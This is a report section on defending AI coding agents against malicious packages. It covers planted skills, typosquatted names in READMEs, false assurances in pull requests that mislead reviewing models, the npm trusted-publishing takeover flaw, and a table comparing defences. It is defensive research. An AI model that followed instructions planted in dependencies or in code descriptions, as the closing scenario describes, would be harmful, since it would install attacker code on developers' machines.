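Packages can carry text for agents as well as code. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reports that pnpm 12.11 can place skills from a project's direct dependencies into agent folders such as Claude Code's, but only after somebody approves them. The approval step gives developers a chance to read new standing instructions before an agent does, although a false rule about which library to use could still look reasonable.

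### Sandboxes and human approval

A sandbox limits the damage when other defences miss a malicious package. If the agent can reach only PyPI, it can't install packages from an added registry, and malicious code will have trouble sending data to the attacker. The sandbox helps most when the developer keeps passwords and cloud credentials out of it. Stolen data could still leave through any permitted site that accepts uploads.

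Codex blocks network access by default, while Claude Code relies more on a second model's review. For their build-script test, Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex full network access so that it could reach their registry. With the default settings, the install would probably have failed or needed approval, so the poor scores in that test reflect the agent's judgment, not the risk to someone who leaves the sandbox on.

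Sharma and colleagues mention another safeguard, by Yan, which takes snapshots of the agent's files so that it can undo a destructive command. Restoring a snapshot could recover a manifest or remove an unwanted package, but it can't retrieve a password that has already left the machine.

Human approval works less well as a defence when people face many prompts. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports an estimate by Bloom Security, a software security company, that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer machine, not counting indirect dependencies. Approving each one would mean about 12 prompts a day, on top of those for other commands. Bloom's figures come from its own customers, and it has an interest in the problem looking large, but even a fifth as many prompts would encourage people to approve them without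 checking.

A prompt also has to show the developer the details that matter, and an install command that refers to a requirements file doesn't show the registry named in that file. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that harnesses open such files before running the command and display any unfamiliar source. A harness could then let routine installs proceed and prompt only for a new registry, an unknown package or a request to run an install script. No one appears to have tested whether developers make better decisions with fewer, more informative prompts. The best related evidence is an experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in which a second model reviewed permission requests and prevented most of the harmful effects.

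### Review without the author's assurances

Someone who deliberately submits flawed code also writes its description, so a statement there that an expert has checked the code is not independent evidence. In the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, such statements changed how readily models flagged code but did not make the models better at finding flaws.

A reviewer can avoid this by using the rest of the project, tests and a static analyzer to assess the code before reading the description. Shahriar and colleagues recommend this order but haven't tested it.

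On the second reading, the reviewer can check each claim, as Melo and colleagues advise. For example, if the description says that a dependency is the official replacement for an older one, the older project's own page should confirm it. The order also matters when one agent writes code and another reviews it. If the reviewing agent starts with the first agent's summary, a false claim that misled the first agent can mislead the reviewer too.

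### Trusted publishing

Developers can't do much about a malicious release that comes from a legitimate account, so registries have tried to make accounts harder to abuse. One measure, trusted publishing, replaces long-lived passwords and tokens, which attackers can steal and use later. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

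In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm identified the repository. Zorz explains that npm recorded the repository's name but ignored its permanent ID number. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. A stranger could then register it, add a workflow with the expected filename, and publish new versions of the package. These versions would have valid provenance that accurately named the stranger's repository.

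Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That is an average of several hundred each, so most were obscure. The researchers carried out the full attack only on a package they owned, and nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw maliciously. Adebayo writes that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages, but this doesn't mean the package contained malware.

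Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a change on October 2. A new publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours if nobody uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether npm has done the same for packages that were already using trusted publishing, which may include many of the vulnerable ones.

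Trusted publishing can also let malicious packages through when it works as designed. On June 1, 2026, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a worm that steals credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they used a maintainer's compromised account to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches of the real repository. The project had protected its main branch, but the attackers never touched it. npm accepted the releases, and their provenance was valid.

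Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argues that trusted publishing checks who published a release, which doesn't help if an attacker has deceived that person. The axios case partly supports this. The attackers used a long-lived token, which trusted publishing makes unnecessary. But they also had remote access to the maintainer's computer, so they might have been able to start an approved workflow instead.

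With staged publishing, the workflow uploads a release, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. According to npm's documentation, this is the default for trusted publishing arrangements created after September 3, 2026, and older ones are unchanged. GitHub expects that, around January 2027, tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish directly. Staged publishing could stop an attacker who controls only the automated build, though a maintainer might still approve a bad release out of habit.

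npm has also made stolen accounts less useful. InfoQ (2026) reports that it blocks high-impact accounts from making changes for 72 hours after someone changes their email address or logs in with a recovery code. The real maintainer then has time to notice.

### Which attacks each defense covers

The table covers attacks that work through packages. A false assurance about the project's own code does not involve installing anything, so only review and testing can catch it.

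| Defense | Lookalike or invented name | Untrusted registry | Vulnerable version | Malicious release of a real package | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security instructions | Not tested separately | Helps if the instruction mentions sources | Helps if the instruction mentions versions | Not tested | Small tests on agents |
| Review after install | Not tested | Finds it late | Not tested | Not tested | One test, ten installs |
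| Pre-install hook | Yes, for names close to popular ones or new to PyPI | Yes | Yes, if a fix exists | Only once the database lists it | Tested on the cases it was built for |
| YUL | Only if nobody has registered the name | No | Yes, when the agent writes the version | No; may select it | Tested on agents, without planted text |
| PackMonitor | Only if the name isn't on its list | No | No | No | Tested on small models in chat |
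| Approved-package list | Yes | Yes, if other sources are out of reach | Only if it covers versions | Only if it covers versions | Recommended |
| Lockfile | Only if it predates the attack | Only if it predates the attack | No; preserves it | Yes, until an update | Inferred from past attacks |
| Waiting period | Only if the package is new | Depends on the registry's dates | No; may delay the fix | Yes, if someone finds it in time | Past attacks; cost at one company |
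| Blocked install scripts | Delays the code | Delays the code | No | Delays the code | Default in npm and pnpm; effect not measured |
| Restricted network | Limits theft | Yes | Limits theft | Limits theft | Little direct testing |
| Human approval | If the person notices | If the prompt shows it | If the person checks | Unlikely | Users approve most prompts |
| Trusted publishing | No | No | No | Stops some stolen credentials from working | Attackers have got past it |

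Suppose an outsider changes one package name in a Python project's README. The new name differs from a popular library's only by a hyphen, and the outsider registered it on PyPI ten days ago. In the pull request, the outsider writes that the change fixes a broken install line. A maintainer who reads only this description may well merge the change, but would see how new the package is by looking it up.

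A developer then asks an agent to set up the project. The agent may correct the name itself, as most of the pairings in Bagmar and Saraf's study usually did, or it may copy the line. The hook would block the command because the name resembles a popular one and because the package is less than 30 days old. If the real library isn't in the hook's set of popular packages, only the age check would block the command, and it would stop doing so three weeks later.

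Without the hook, the package passes a seven-day waiting period. It also passes YUL and PackMonitor, because the package exists. An approved-package list blocks it, and so does a strict install from an existing lockfile, unless the agent responds by updating the lockfile. Trusted publishing does not block it, because the attacker is the package's legitimate owner and can give it valid provenance.

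If the install goes ahead, the package's code runs during the build or on first import. In a sandbox that contains no credentials and can reach only PyPI, there is little for the code to steal, and sending data out is difficult. But the setup appears to have worked, and the wrong package name is still in the README, so the next developer may follow it outside a sandbox.
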